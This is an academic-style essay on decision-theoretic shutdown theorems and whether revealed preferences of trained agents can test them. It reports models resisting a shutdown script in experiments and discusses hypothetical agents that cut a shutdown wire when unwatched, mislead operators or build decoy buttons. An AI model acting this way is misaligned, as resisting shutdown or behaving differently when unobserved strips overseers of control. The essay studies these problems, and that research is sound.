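# Revealed-preference objections to applying shutdown theorems to trained agents

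## The shutdown theorems and the conditions they place on an agent

Shutdown theorems are results in decision theory showing that an artificial agent whose preferences meet certain conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. A trained AI system has no declared preferences, so anyone applying the theorems to it must first infer its preferences from its behaviour. Critics object that every possible pattern of behaviour fits some preference ordering that satisfies the best-known of the theorems' conditions. If they are right, it is unclear what the theorems can still predict about such a system.

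### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues posed the underlying problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they studied shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, since it will usually achieve more of that goal if it keeps running. They used a shutdown button as a small formal model of the wider difficulty of correcting AI systems, and did not expect engineers to attach literal buttons to machines.

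The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, narrowed this to the task of designing a powerful agent that

1. shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button,
2. leaves the button alone, neither preventing a press nor causing one, and
3. is otherwise competent at pursuing its goals.

Many existing systems, such as MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, meet the first two requirements because they don't represent the possibility of being switched off and have no means of preventing it. Thornley is concerned with agents that could disable the switch, copy themselves to another server, or make promises and threats. The third requirement excludes agents that are safe to switch off only because they do nothing. If developers could get safety only by giving up usefulness, they might build a useful but unsafe agent instead.

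Soares and colleagues forbid an agent from causing its own shutdown because they worry that an agent that wants the button pressed, but cannot reach it, might deliberately do harm to make its programmers press it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, nevertheless drops this half of the requirement, since an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

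### Thornley's framework

Thornley borrows most of his framework from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning (training by reward). At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, so two trajectories can pass through the same states and still differ in the agent's actions.

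Thornley omits the standard model's reward function because reward shapes an agent during training, and his model describes an agent whose training is over. This agent already has a policy, a learned rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, at each point.

He assumes that one can model this finished agent as if it had beliefs and preferences. He suggests that readers who dislike talk of machines knowing and wanting can substitute "acts like it knows", as MuZero acts like it knows that a rook is worth more than a knight. The agent's beliefs assign to each action in each state a probability distribution over trajectories, which he calls a lottery. These probabilities are the agent's own estimates and may be badly wrong. Its preferences are between lotteries, and a single trajectory counts as the lottery that gives it probability 1.

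An agent weakly prefers one lottery to another if, roughly, it regards the first as at least as good as the second. Three other relations are defined in terms of weak preference. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X. It is indifferent between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other, and it has a preferential gap between them if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

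Indifference and a preferential gap are easy to confuse because the agent has no strict preference in either case. The difference shows when one option improves slightly. Suppose an agent whose job is to discover facts has no strict preference between a short trajectory and a long one, each with three discovered facts, and the long one then gains a fourth. If the agent was indifferent, it now prefers the long trajectory, but if it had a preferential gap, it may still have no strict preference.

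An agent prefers one action to another in a state if it prefers the lottery that the first action leads to. Thornley then assumes that an agent never takes an action that it strictly disprefers to some other available action. This assumption is the formal link between preference and behaviour in his framework. He does not assume the converse, that an agent disprefers any action it never takes.

The option set is everything available to the agent in a given choice. In what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state it contains three actions:

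- Leave: the agent does not touch the button, and by its own estimate the probability of a press at the next step is g.
- Prevent: the agent tries to stop a press, which lowers the probability to f.
- Cause: the agent tries to bring a press about, which raises the probability to h.

So 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1. Only two states can follow. Either someone or something has pressed the button and the agent shuts down at once, or the button is unpressed and the agent carries on. The three actions change only how likely each state is, so the agent gives up nothing by interfering with the button. Thornley drops that idealization in his Third Theorem.

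### The First Theorem

The First Theorem links what an agent prefers to what it does at the button. It has six conditions.

- Option Set Independence: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y when choosing from one option set, it weakly prefers X to Y when choosing from any other. Adding a third lottery Z to the choice does not disturb the preference.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose, or simply get, after each available action and in each state that might follow. It uses the predictions to work out which lottery each action amounts to.
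- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in what it did in shutdown-influencing states. It may care a great deal about whether the button ends up pressed. It does not care, for its own sake, about whether it tried to interfere.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, moving probability from one part to the other makes no difference to it. An agent indifferent between X and Y is also indifferent between a lottery with chances of 10% for X, 40% for Y and 50% for Z, and a lottery with 30%, 20% and 50%.
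- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and weakly prefers Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance of X, with Y otherwise.

In a shutdown-influencing state, an agent that meets all six conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the lottery it expects with the button unpressed to the lottery it expects with the button pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably choose Cause.

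To see how the proof works, let U be the unpressed lottery and P the pressed lottery, and let f, g and h be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Prevent then gives the agent a 90% chance of U, Leave gives it 50% and Cause 10%. If the agent prefers U to P, Better Chances implies that it prefers Prevent to Leave and Cause, because Prevent gives the highest chance of U. By the link between preference and behaviour, it therefore never chooses Leave or Cause.

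Most of the full proof deals with a complication that this sketch omits. There are three Us and three Ps, one of each for every action, because the agent's action at the button is part of every trajectory that follows. Being shut down after Prevent and being shut down after Leave are therefore different outcomes. Better Chances applies to two fixed lotteries and does not on its own compare a mixture of one pair with a mixture of another. Under Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, the agent is indifferent between each trajectory that follows Prevent and the matching trajectory that follows Leave. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries extends this from trajectories to lotteries, so the agent is indifferent among the three Ps and among the three Us. By transitivity, if the agent prefers the U to the P for one action, it does so for every action. Backward Induction supplies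 the premise that the agent sees each action as a mixture of a U and a P.

Completeness, the requirement that an agent have no preferential gaps, is not one of the six conditions. The theorem applies to agents with gaps, but it predicts manipulation only where the agent has a strict preference between U and P. If the agent instead has a gap between U and P, Better Chances implies that it also has no preference between a higher and a lower chance of U, and so none between Prevent, Leave and Cause. The Second Theorem addresses whether useful agents can have such gaps across many situations.

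### The Second Theorem

The Second Theorem has three conditions: Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. An agent satisfies Completeness if, for any two lotteries, it weakly prefers at least one to the other. If such an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, it prefers a lottery to X exactly when it prefers that lottery to Y, and it prefers X to a lottery exactly when it prefers Y to that lottery.

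Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so an agent that lacks a preference between lotteries X and Y must be indifferent between them. If it prefers some third lottery to X, Transitivity implies that it also prefers that lottery to Y. The other cases of the proof follow in the same way. Under Option Set Independence, the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available, so the proof can leave the other options out.

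Thornley illustrates this with the fact-discovering agent. Its trajectory can be short, with an early shutdown, or long, and in either case it can discover from 0 to 5 facts. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer among trajectories of the same length. It can then lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs made of one short and one long trajectory.

Suppose the agent lacks a preference between short-with-3 and long-with-3. It prefers long-with-4 to long-with-3, so by the theorem it also prefers long-with-4 to short-with-3. Likewise, it prefers long-with-3 to long-with-2, so it also prefers short-with-3 to long-with-2. For each short trajectory, there is therefore at most one long trajectory where the agent lacks a preference between the two. Since there are six short trajectories, it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs. An agent that cares only about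 the number of facts, and not about the time of shutdown itself, reaches this maximum. It is indifferent in the six pairs with equal numbers but still has a preference in the other 30, favoring the long trajectory in 15 and the short one in 15.

Thornley calls the example too precise. A useful agent need not have exactly this pattern, and he claims only that it must generally prefer more facts to fewer when shutdown comes at the same time. But if an agent meets these three conditions and has many preferences among same-length trajectories, it will also have many preferences between trajectories of different lengths. By the First Theorem, it will then prefer Prevent or Cause over Leave in many situations.

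One step in the argument is informal, and the later dispute is partly about it. Thornley holds that a competent agent must have many preferences between same-length trajectories because an agent without them "couldn't be relied upon" to choose the trajectories with more facts. This infers preference from reliable behaviour, whereas his framework links them in the opposite direction. The inference is natural, but the framework does not guarantee it, because it allows an agent to reliably pick one of two options between which it has no preference.

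### The Third Theorem

In the First Theorem's setting, manipulation uses no resources, but a real agent would need time, energy and computation for it. Thornley offers the Third Theorem in response to the hope that this might deter the agent.

He assumes that a number, called utility, can represent how far the agent achieves its goals at each timestep. The conditions are Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness and a new one, Pareto Indifference, which requires the agent to be indifferent between two trajectories that have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown. Given this, a list of numbers is enough to describe a trajectory. For example, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means utility 6 at the first step, utility 2 at the second, and shutdown at the third.

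The theorem also requires the agent to be patient. In Thornley's definition, a patient agent will accept a loss of e at an earlier step in return for a gain of ke at a later one, and will turn down a gain of e at the earlier step if it would lead to a loss of le later. The smaller the multipliers k and l at which it makes these choices, the more patient it is. Thornley calls an agent minimally patient if it makes both choices in at least one scenario. An agent that isn't even minimally patient would always maximize utility at the next step, and he doubts that it would be very useful.

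Two trajectories can be identical up to some step, after which the first continues and the second ends in shutdown. By Completeness, the agent prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent between them.

- The agent prefers to go on. By the first trade, there is a version of the longer trajectory with e less at an earlier step and ke more later that it likes better still. By Transitivity it prefers this version to the shutdown trajectory, so it would give up e early on to avoid being shut down.
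- The agent prefers the shutdown. By the second trade, there is a version of the longer trajectory with e more at the earlier step and le less later that it likes even less than the original. So it prefers the shutdown trajectory to that one too, and would forgo the extra e in order to be shut down.
- The agent is indifferent. Then both conclusions follow.

With a preferential gap between the two trajectories none of the three cases would hold and the proof would not start.

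Thornley's illustration again uses the fact-discovering agent, which gets one unit of utility per fact. Suppose the agent is indifferent to adding a timestep with no discoveries just before shutdown, as in ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ versus ⟨50, shutdown⟩. Suppose also that it prefers 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first, which takes only modest patience. Then it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and, by Transitivity, to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It would therefore give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second and discover 101 facts there.

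The multiplier k in this example is 2.02. With a k of 1.01, the agent would give up 100 facts at the first step for the same 101 at the second. A more patient agent would thus sacrifice more, which is an uncomfortable result because patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

Strictly, the theorem establishes only preferences between trajectories with different utilities and shutdown times, and it includes no act of tampering with a button. Thornley is careful to write only that these preferences suggest a willingness to spend resources on manipulation. That suggestion is reasonable if the agent would otherwise have used the resources to discover those 50 facts, and if the same resources are enough to prevent the shutdown in some way.

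### Which condition to break

| Condition | First Theorem | Second Theorem | Third Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | yes | yes | yes |
| Transitivity | yes | yes | yes |
| Completeness | no | yes | yes |
| Backward Induction | yes | no | no |
| Better Chances | yes | no | no |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | yes | no | no |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | yes | no | no |
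| Pareto Indifference | no | no | yes |
| Patience | no | no | yes |

Soares and colleagues had already proved that an agent maximizing expected utility has an incentive to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if its utility function assigns too little value to shutting down on command, and an incentive to cause the press if it assigns too much. Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents, including some whose preferences no utility function can represent, and his First Theorem adds the conditions under which an agent with an incentive to manipulate the button will do so. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, have since reproved his results, assuming that preferences about the shutdown instruction and preferences about the task are independent.

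Thornley offers the theorems as a checklist, not as a proof that safe shutdown is impossible. He argues that we can be no more confident that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone than we are that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. (This slightly overstates the point, since an agent could meet every condition and still have no preference about the button in the situations it actually encounters, though the Second Theorem makes that unlikely for a useful agent.) He therefore asks, for each condition, whether developers could feasibly train a useful agent to violate it, and whether violating it would help keep the agent safe to shut down. On a first pass, he finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

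He quickly rejects giving up some of the conditions. An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead, and he thinks Better Chances is a minimum requirement for acting sensibly under uncertainty. Developers could perhaps train a useful agent to violate Transitivity, but he does not see how that would stop it from interfering with the button. Impatience would help, but it would directly make the agent less useful. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has a concrete proposal for violating Option Set Independence, which adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function so that the agent is always indifferent to a press. Soares and colleagues examined a version of this and found that such an agent would not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that the new systems it builds also obey shutdown commands.

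Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is the obvious condition to violate, since one could train an agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could know whether the training had worked. An agent punished for physically blocking the button may have learned only not to block it physically, and may still mislead its operators or build a decoy button. Or it may have learned a general aversion to interference that is too weak to deter it when it meets a much larger opportunity than any it saw in training.

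Thorstad raises a different objection to the same condition. If people ask the agent to shut down before it can touch the button, their request is evidence that carrying on would end badly. The agent may then come to prefer the pressed lottery, in which case the First Theorem predicts Cause instead of Prevent. The request also becomes part of the trajectory. An agent that cares about respecting human wishes will not be indifferent between ignoring a request and honouring it, so it breaks the condition without any special training about buttons. This is a fair point about agents that do care in that way, and it makes the condition look less innocuous. It does not show that training will produce such agents, and Thornley's two doubts, about generality and strength, apply as much to a learned respect for requests as to a learned aversion to tampering.

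That leaves Completeness, which Thornley was exploring as the condition to break, by training agents to have preferential gaps between trajectories of different lengths. This plan assumes that an agent's behaviour can reveal whether it has such gaps. Critics challenge that assumption because, if every policy fits some complete and transitive ordering, no observation could show that an agent violates Completeness or Transitivity.

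## What it means to read a preference off behaviour

What behaviour can show about an agent's preferences depends on what "the agent prefers X to Y" means. The phrase has three common readings.

- On the behaviourist reading, it summarizes choices the agent has already made. With X and Y both available, the agent took X.
- On the dispositional reading, it describes what the agent would choose, including in choices it has never faced.
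- On the mentalist reading, it describes an inner state of the agent that, together with its beliefs, causes its choices.

In everyday life, people's past choices are usually a good guide to what they will choose next and what they like. Someone who has always ordered the soup will probably order it tomorrow, and probably likes it better than the salad. Past choices are a less reliable guide for a trained AI system, because its developers have seen only a finite sample of its choices, want to know what it would choose in other cases, and understand little of what goes on inside it.

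### Revealed preference in economics

The behaviourist reading comes from economics. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson proposed deriving the theory of demand from what people buy at given prices, without relying on utility, an inner quantity that economists could not observe. Economists later called this approach revealed preference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes how an economist works out from prices and spending which bundles of goods a shopper could have afforded, then ranks the bundle she bought at least as high as the others. Suppose bread costs 2 and apples cost 1, and she buys 2 loaves and 4 apples, spending 8. She could have bought 3 loaves and 2 apples for the same amount, so the bundle she chose ranks at least as high as that one. Then bread goes up to 3 and she buys 3 loaves and 2 apples, spending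 11. Her old bundle would have cost only 10, so the new bundle now ranks at least as high as the old one, the reverse of the first ranking.

Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, an agent that chooses X from a set containing Y never chooses Y without also choosing X from any set that contains both. Suppose an agent accepts only research task A when the choice is between A and B, but only B when task C is also available. This violates the axiom. The first choice puts A above B and the second puts B above A, so no single ordering of the tasks fits both. Ranking A and B equally doesn't help, because the agent would then accept either.

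Choices can satisfy the weak axiom and still be intransitive if the observer has seen too few of them. Suppose the agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and never faces all three at once. These choices satisfy the axiom because no pair of options appears in more than one set. Any choice from all three would violate it. If the agent took A, for instance, it would reject C, which it earlier chose over A. The weak axiom guarantees a transitive ordering only for an observer who has seen choices from every set of two or three options. Economists cannot observe shoppers that thoroughly, so they use a strong axiom, which rules out cycles across separate choices.

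Reading preferences off choices also tends to make them look complete. Once the agent has chosen between two options, the observer ranks them, so an agent that always chooses something seems to have no preferential gaps among the options it has faced. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) objects to this step. If someone takes a banana when an apple is available, her preferences permitted the banana, but they may have permitted the apple too. Someone unable to compare the two would still take one if she had to choose. This also makes the weak axiom harder to test, because the axiom concerns everything an agent would be willing to choose, and an observer usually sees only what it took. An agent that took A the first time and B the second may have been willing to take either one both times.

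Amartya Sen objected that revealed preference conflates what a person chooses with what makes her better off. In *Rational Fools* (1977) he argued that people choose partly from commitment, for example to a tradition or a moral rule, and not only for their own welfare. An ordering that sums up a person's choices may therefore be a poor guide to how well off the options would leave her. This objection does little to weaken the shutdown theorems, because they make no claim about an agent's welfare, and an agent that blocks its shutdown button out of habit or principle still blocks it. Sen's other well-known objection, that a sensible person's choice between two options can depend on what else is on offer, matters more here because it bears on Option Set Independence.

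### The dispute over mentalism

Many philosophers think that the behaviourist reading confuses preferences with the evidence for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes this view, arguing that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. It groups machines with plants and institutions as things that have no states of mind but whose behaviour can look like choice. An observer can reconstruct preferences from the choices of such things without claiming that they really have preferences.

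Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), argues that preferences cannot be patterns of choice because preferences lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, so his choice does not reveal that he prefers death to life with her. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), compare preferences and beliefs to electrons, which physicists accept as real because their best theories need them. Dietrich and List do not conclude that economists should turn to studying brain processes.

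Other philosophers defend a larger role for behaviour. Samir Okasha's *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2016) holds that mentalism suits decision theory when it is used to describe how agents behave, but that the normative theory of how they should choose needs a behaviourist interpretation. Johanna Thoma's *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) answers the argument from belief. She argues that it shows only that an observer needs some facts about the agent's mind to say which options the agent is choosing between, and that preference can still be a matter of behaviour once the observer has described them.

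The shutdown theorems do not fit neatly into Okasha's division. Thornley places them in a third branch, "constructive decision theory", which concerns how people want artificial agents to behave and how to build them to behave that way. Part of that work is descriptive, since a developer needs to know what a given agent will do. Thornley's framework also comes close to Thoma's compromise, because the agent's beliefs enter it through the lotteries its actions lead to.

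### One choice, two unknowns

Beliefs make trouble for anyone who wants to infer preferences from choices. Suppose the fact-discovering agent can search a safe archive that certainly holds 3 facts, or a risky one that holds either 10 facts or none. Let 3 facts have utility 1 and no facts utility 0. An agent that maximizes expected utility will take the risky archive if its probability of finding 10 facts, multiplied by its utility for 10 facts, exceeds 1. Two quite different agents meet this condition:

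| | Probability of 10 facts | Utility of 10 facts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident agent | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| Eager agent | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |

Both agents take the risky archive, although the confident agent cares little about the extra facts. If both come to believe that the chance of 10 facts is one half, the products become 0.6 for the confident agent and 2 for the other, and the confident agent switches to the safe archive. An observer who had seen only the original choice could not have predicted the switch.

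In a discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, his set of theorems about agents with preferential gaps, Sami Petersen pointed out that choices alone don't determine preferences. In expected utility theory, beliefs and preferences together produce a choice, so an observer who has only the choice has "one equation in two unknowns". Economists often get around this by assuming that people's beliefs match the objective chances, or that their utility function has a particular form. Neither assumption is safe for a trained agent, whose beliefs may be badly wrong.

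An agent that leaves its shutdown button alone may not care whether it keeps running, or it may care a great deal but believe that any attempt to prevent a press would fail. In Thornley's terms, the second agent is not in a shutdown-influencing state, because by its own estimate Prevent would not lower the chance of a press. So an observer who knows only the agent's choices cannot tell whether the First Theorem applies to it.

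More observations help, but interpreting them requires an assumption about the agent's preferences. An experimenter could let the agent choose between winning a prize if the risky archive is full and winning the same prize if a fair coin lands heads. If the agent bets on the archive, it presumably thinks the archive is more likely than not to be full. This inference assumes that the agent values the prize equally however it is won. When the agent's preferences are over full trajectories, how it won the prize is part of the outcome, and the agent may care about that.

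In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give one set of assumptions that is enough to separate goals from beliefs. They study machines that learn goals from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid quickly. Clip A takes the robot to the left edge of the grid and has a penalty of 1, while clip B has a penalty of 2. A person who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers B. Someone with the same goal who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers A. If the grid does not wrap around but the learner assumes that this second person knows that, the learner wrongly infers that she sees a large reward on the left.

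Their solution is to score a clip by the reward collected during it plus the person's own estimate of what the final state is worth. They assume that some reward function on states and actions expresses her preferences between lotteries over full trajectories, and that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. If both assumptions hold, then whenever a reward function and a value estimate together fit her choices between clips, that reward function expresses her real preferences, even if her beliefs are mistaken. This result is useful, but it is little help in testing for Completeness, because assuming that a reward function expresses an agent's preferences all but rules out preferential gaps before the observer has seen any choices.

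Experiments on existing models face the same ambiguity. Thorstad discusses one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to request problems, the resistance disappeared.

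The models' original choices fit a preference for staying on, or a preference for following instructions combined with a belief that the instruction was to finish the problems. The DeepMind result favours the second explanation, since telling a model how to comply should change its beliefs more than its goals. The result is not conclusive, because a more explicit request may also have more influence on a model that would rather continue.

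### Which reading the theorems need

Thornley uses the theorems to predict whether agents will manipulate a shutdown button in situations that nobody has yet observed. A summary of past choices has no implications for those situations. The preferences in the theorems must therefore be at least dispositions to choose, even though his phrase "acts like it wants" sounds behaviourist.

In his later work on training agents to have incomplete preferences, Thornley explicitly defines preferring X to Y as reliably choosing X in a choice between the two. He notes that a preference might also involve a disposition to feel happier about the prospect of X, to represent X as more rewarding, or to judge that X is better, but he leaves these out of the definition. This repairs the informal step in his argument for the Second Theorem, because reliable choice now implies preference by definition. But any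 firm habit now counts as a preference too, such as always taking the option at the top of a list.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 language models from ten providers. They defined preferences as dispositions to choose, which let them set aside whether the models are conscious. They made each model pick one of two tasks and then carry it out, because most earlier studies had only asked models what they would prefer. Several models strongly favoured an option because of its position in the prompt, and Wang and colleagues removed this effect statistically before scoring the tasks. That correction is reasonable, but the choices alone don't justify it, because position influenced them just as the content of the tasks did. Calling one influence a bias and the other a preference requires a prior view about which features of an option count.

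The First Theorem raises a further difficulty for the behaviourist, because the agent never chooses directly between the unpressed and the pressed lottery. The behaviourist would have to infer a preference between them from whether the agent chooses Prevent, Leave or Cause, which is the behaviour the theorem is supposed to predict. The Second Theorem avoids this problem because it derives different-length preferences from same-length ones, and ordinary tasks provide evidence of those. But the derivation works only if the agent's preferences satisfy Completeness and Transitivity in choices that nobody has observed, which past choices alone cannot establish.

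The theorems' logic does not require mentalism, though evidence about a model's inner workings could help an observer work out its dispositions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures utility by the scores that a model gives to the options on a menu, just before it turns them into probabilities. Researchers can read these scores directly in open-weight models, but must estimate them from choices in closed ones. Under the standard conversion into probabilities, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over the other. A difference of 1.1, for example, means odds of about three to one. An observer could also estimate those odds by repeating the choice many times, so the scores measure the same disposition more precisely. A mentalist would look further back in the network, at whatever produces the scores.

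### One policy under the three readings

Suppose developers train the fact-discovering agent in rooms with a shutdown button whose wire it could cut. An operator watches all 1,000 training episodes, and the agent never cuts the wire. But the policy it has learned would cut the wire in any room where nobody is watching.

On the behaviourist reading, the agent prefers leaving the wire alone to cutting it, because it left the wire alone all 1,000 times. On the dispositional reading, it prefers to leave the wire alone when someone is watching and to cut it otherwise. Safety depends on this second description, which no one could infer from the training record.

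The mentalist reading depends on why the network behaves as it does. The network may represent shutdown as the end of its search for facts and predict that a watching operator would stop it from interfering, in which case a mentalist would say that it prefers to keep running. Or it may have learned only to clear cables out of its way in empty rooms, and have no representation of shutdown. Both kinds of network would cut the wire in the same rooms. But if misleading the operator by email were the only way to prevent shutdown, the first might do it and the second would have no reason to. The 1,000 training episodes fit both equally well, and they also fit a third network that would never cut the wire.

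## How any policy can be described as maximizing a complete, transitive ordering

For any policy, one can rank trajectories by how closely they follow it. This ordering is complete and transitive, and the agent's actual behaviour ranks highest. Writing down the ordering requires already knowing the policy, but the ordering still qualifies, because Completeness and Transitivity concern only the form of an agent's preferences. An agent that cared only about acting exactly as it does would satisfy both.

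Two constructions from 2018 define a reward function in terms of behaviour. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) took the set of all histories in which an agent behaves as its user wants, and defined a function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to that set. An agent that maximizes this reward always behaves as the user wants. They offered this as an existence proof that a suitable reward function is available whenever the desired behaviour is possible, but warned that a learned reward model might be unable to represent it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a similar function to undercut a claim about rational agents. His function equals 1 whenever the agent takes the action its policy would take and 0 otherwise, so every agent maximizes a function of this kind.

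The version below counts departures from the policy instead of rewarding conformity to it. That change, the weights, and the treatment of policies that randomize are variations on these two constructions and appear in neither.

### Counting departures from the policy

Suppose first that the agent's policy is deterministic and that every trajectory eventually ends. The policy gives exactly one action at each point, including points the agent will never reach. A point is the whole trajectory so far, with all its past states and actions.

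The deviation-count ordering gives each trajectory a score equal to minus the number of its actions that the policy would not have taken at that point. A trajectory that follows the policy throughout scores 0, and one with two departures scores −2. A lottery's score is the average of its trajectories' scores, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first lottery's score is at least as high as the second's.

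The ordering is complete because, of any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other. It is transitive because "at least as great as" is transitive for numbers.

The agent's actual choices are best under this ordering. If the agent has already departed from the policy d times when it reaches a given point, following the policy from then on gives a final score of −d, while taking any other action now gives at best −(d + 1). So it strictly prefers the policy's action. This holds for every d, so the ordering also accounts for what the agent would do after a mistake, or after someone had interfered with it.

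Suppose a machine collects facts only on even days. On each of three days, it can either work, which yields one fact, or rest. Its policy is to rest on day 1, work on day 2 and rest on day 3.

| Actions on days 1, 2 and 3 | Days that depart from the policy | Score | Facts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| rest, work, rest | none | 0 | 1 |
| work, work, rest | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| rest, rest, rest | 2 | −1 | 0 |
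| rest, work, work | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| work, rest, rest | 1 and 2 | −2 | 1 |
| work, work, work | 1 and 3 | −2 | 3 |
| rest, rest, work | 2 and 3 | −2 | 1 |
| work, rest, work | 1, 2 and 3 | −3 | 2 |

On day 1, resting leads to a score of 0 and working to a score of −1, so the collector rests. If somebody forces it to work on day 1, it can choose on day 2 between "work, work, rest", which scores −1, and "work, rest, rest", which scores −2, so it works, as its policy requires. The ordering is strange because it ranks a trajectory with one fact above the trajectory with three, but it is complete and transitive.

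The deviation-count ordering still accounts for the agent's choices when the environment involves chance. Suppose that each day's work succeeds only half the time. Resting on day 1 then leads to a lottery over several trajectories, because day 2 may or may not yield a fact. Whatever the probabilities, every trajectory in that lottery scores 0, and every trajectory that begins with work scores −1 or less. The ordering therefore accounts for the choices of an agent with almost any beliefs about its environment, whereas in the earlier case of the two archives, an observer had to know the agent's beliefs before inferring its preferences.

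The proof assumed that an agent that follows the policy now expects to keep following it. An agent that wrongly expected to depart from the policy later might find some other action better now. Unequal penalties solve this, with a departure at step t penalized by (1/3)^t. The penalties for all possible later departures then add up to at most half the penalty for a departure now, so the policy's action is best whatever the agent expects to do afterwards. These weights also keep the total penalty finite if the trajectory never ends.

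Counting departures from the policy matters when trajectories differ in length, as they do when someone can shut the agent down. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps unless the agent is shut down. At step 3, the agent knows that it will be shut down if it leaves the shutdown button alone, and that preventing the press would certainly work. The policy is to leave the button alone. Under Shah's function, doing so earns 3, while preventing the press earns 9 because it loses only the point for step 3, so the policy is not optimal. Under the deviation count, leaving the button alone scores 0 and preventing the press scores −1, so the policy is optimal. Shah's function works when all trajectories have the same length, which is enough for his purpose but not for an argument about shutdown.

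### Policies that randomize

Many trained agents don't always take the same action at a given point. A language model, for example, usually assigns a probability to every possible next word and samples one. For such a policy, we can count only actions with probability zero as departures. All the actions the agent might take then tie for best, and all the others are strictly worse. An agent that expects to keep to its policy never takes an action it strictly disprefers, which is all that Thornley's framework requires of its behaviour.

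This extension loses information. An agent that leaves the shutdown wire alone 99% of the time and cuts it 1% of the time gets the same ordering as one that tosses a fair coin between the two actions, although an operator would much rather have the first. The problem is worse for language models, because the standard conversion of a model's scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. Unless developers cut off the least likely words, as they often do, no trajectory contains a departure from the policy, so every trajectory scores 0 and the ordering ranks them all equally.

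### An agent indifferent between everything

Total indifference is a much simpler way to fit an arbitrary policy. Suppose the agent weakly prefers every lottery to every other. This ordering is complete and transitive because the relation holds between any two lotteries. The agent has no strict preferences, so whatever policy it follows, it never takes an action that it strictly disprefers.

The collector can be described as indifferent only because Thornley's framework does not assume that an agent disprefers the actions it never takes. His later definition equates preference with reliable choice, so a collector that always rests on odd days prefers resting on them and is not indifferent. The deviation-count ordering still works under this definition because it assigns the collector exactly that preference.

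Economists face the same problem with shoppers, since a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles could buy any of them at any price. They usually exclude this case by assuming that, for any bundle, the shopper prefers some similar bundle. A similar assumption seems reasonable for a useful trained agent, but it is an assumption about what the agent wants and doesn't follow from Completeness or Transitivity.

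### Why the agent's actions must be in the trajectory

Counting deviations requires a record of what the agent did, and Thornley's trajectories include the agent's actions. Suppose a machine twitches left or right at every step in some fixed pattern, and the twitches affect nothing else. If trajectories contained only states of the environment, every pattern would produce the same trajectory. Total indifference would still fit the machine's behaviour, but no ordering could rank its pattern above the others.

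When the outcomes are coarser, a policy can even make opposite choices between the same two outcomes. Suppose the collector's preferences concern only the total number of facts. On day 2, with none found, it can work and finish with one fact or rest and finish with none, and it chooses to work. Now suppose someone stops it from working on day 2, so it reaches day 3 with none. It can still work and finish with one fact or rest and finish with none, but this time it rests. If each choice reveals a strict preference, the collector prefers one fact to none and none to one.

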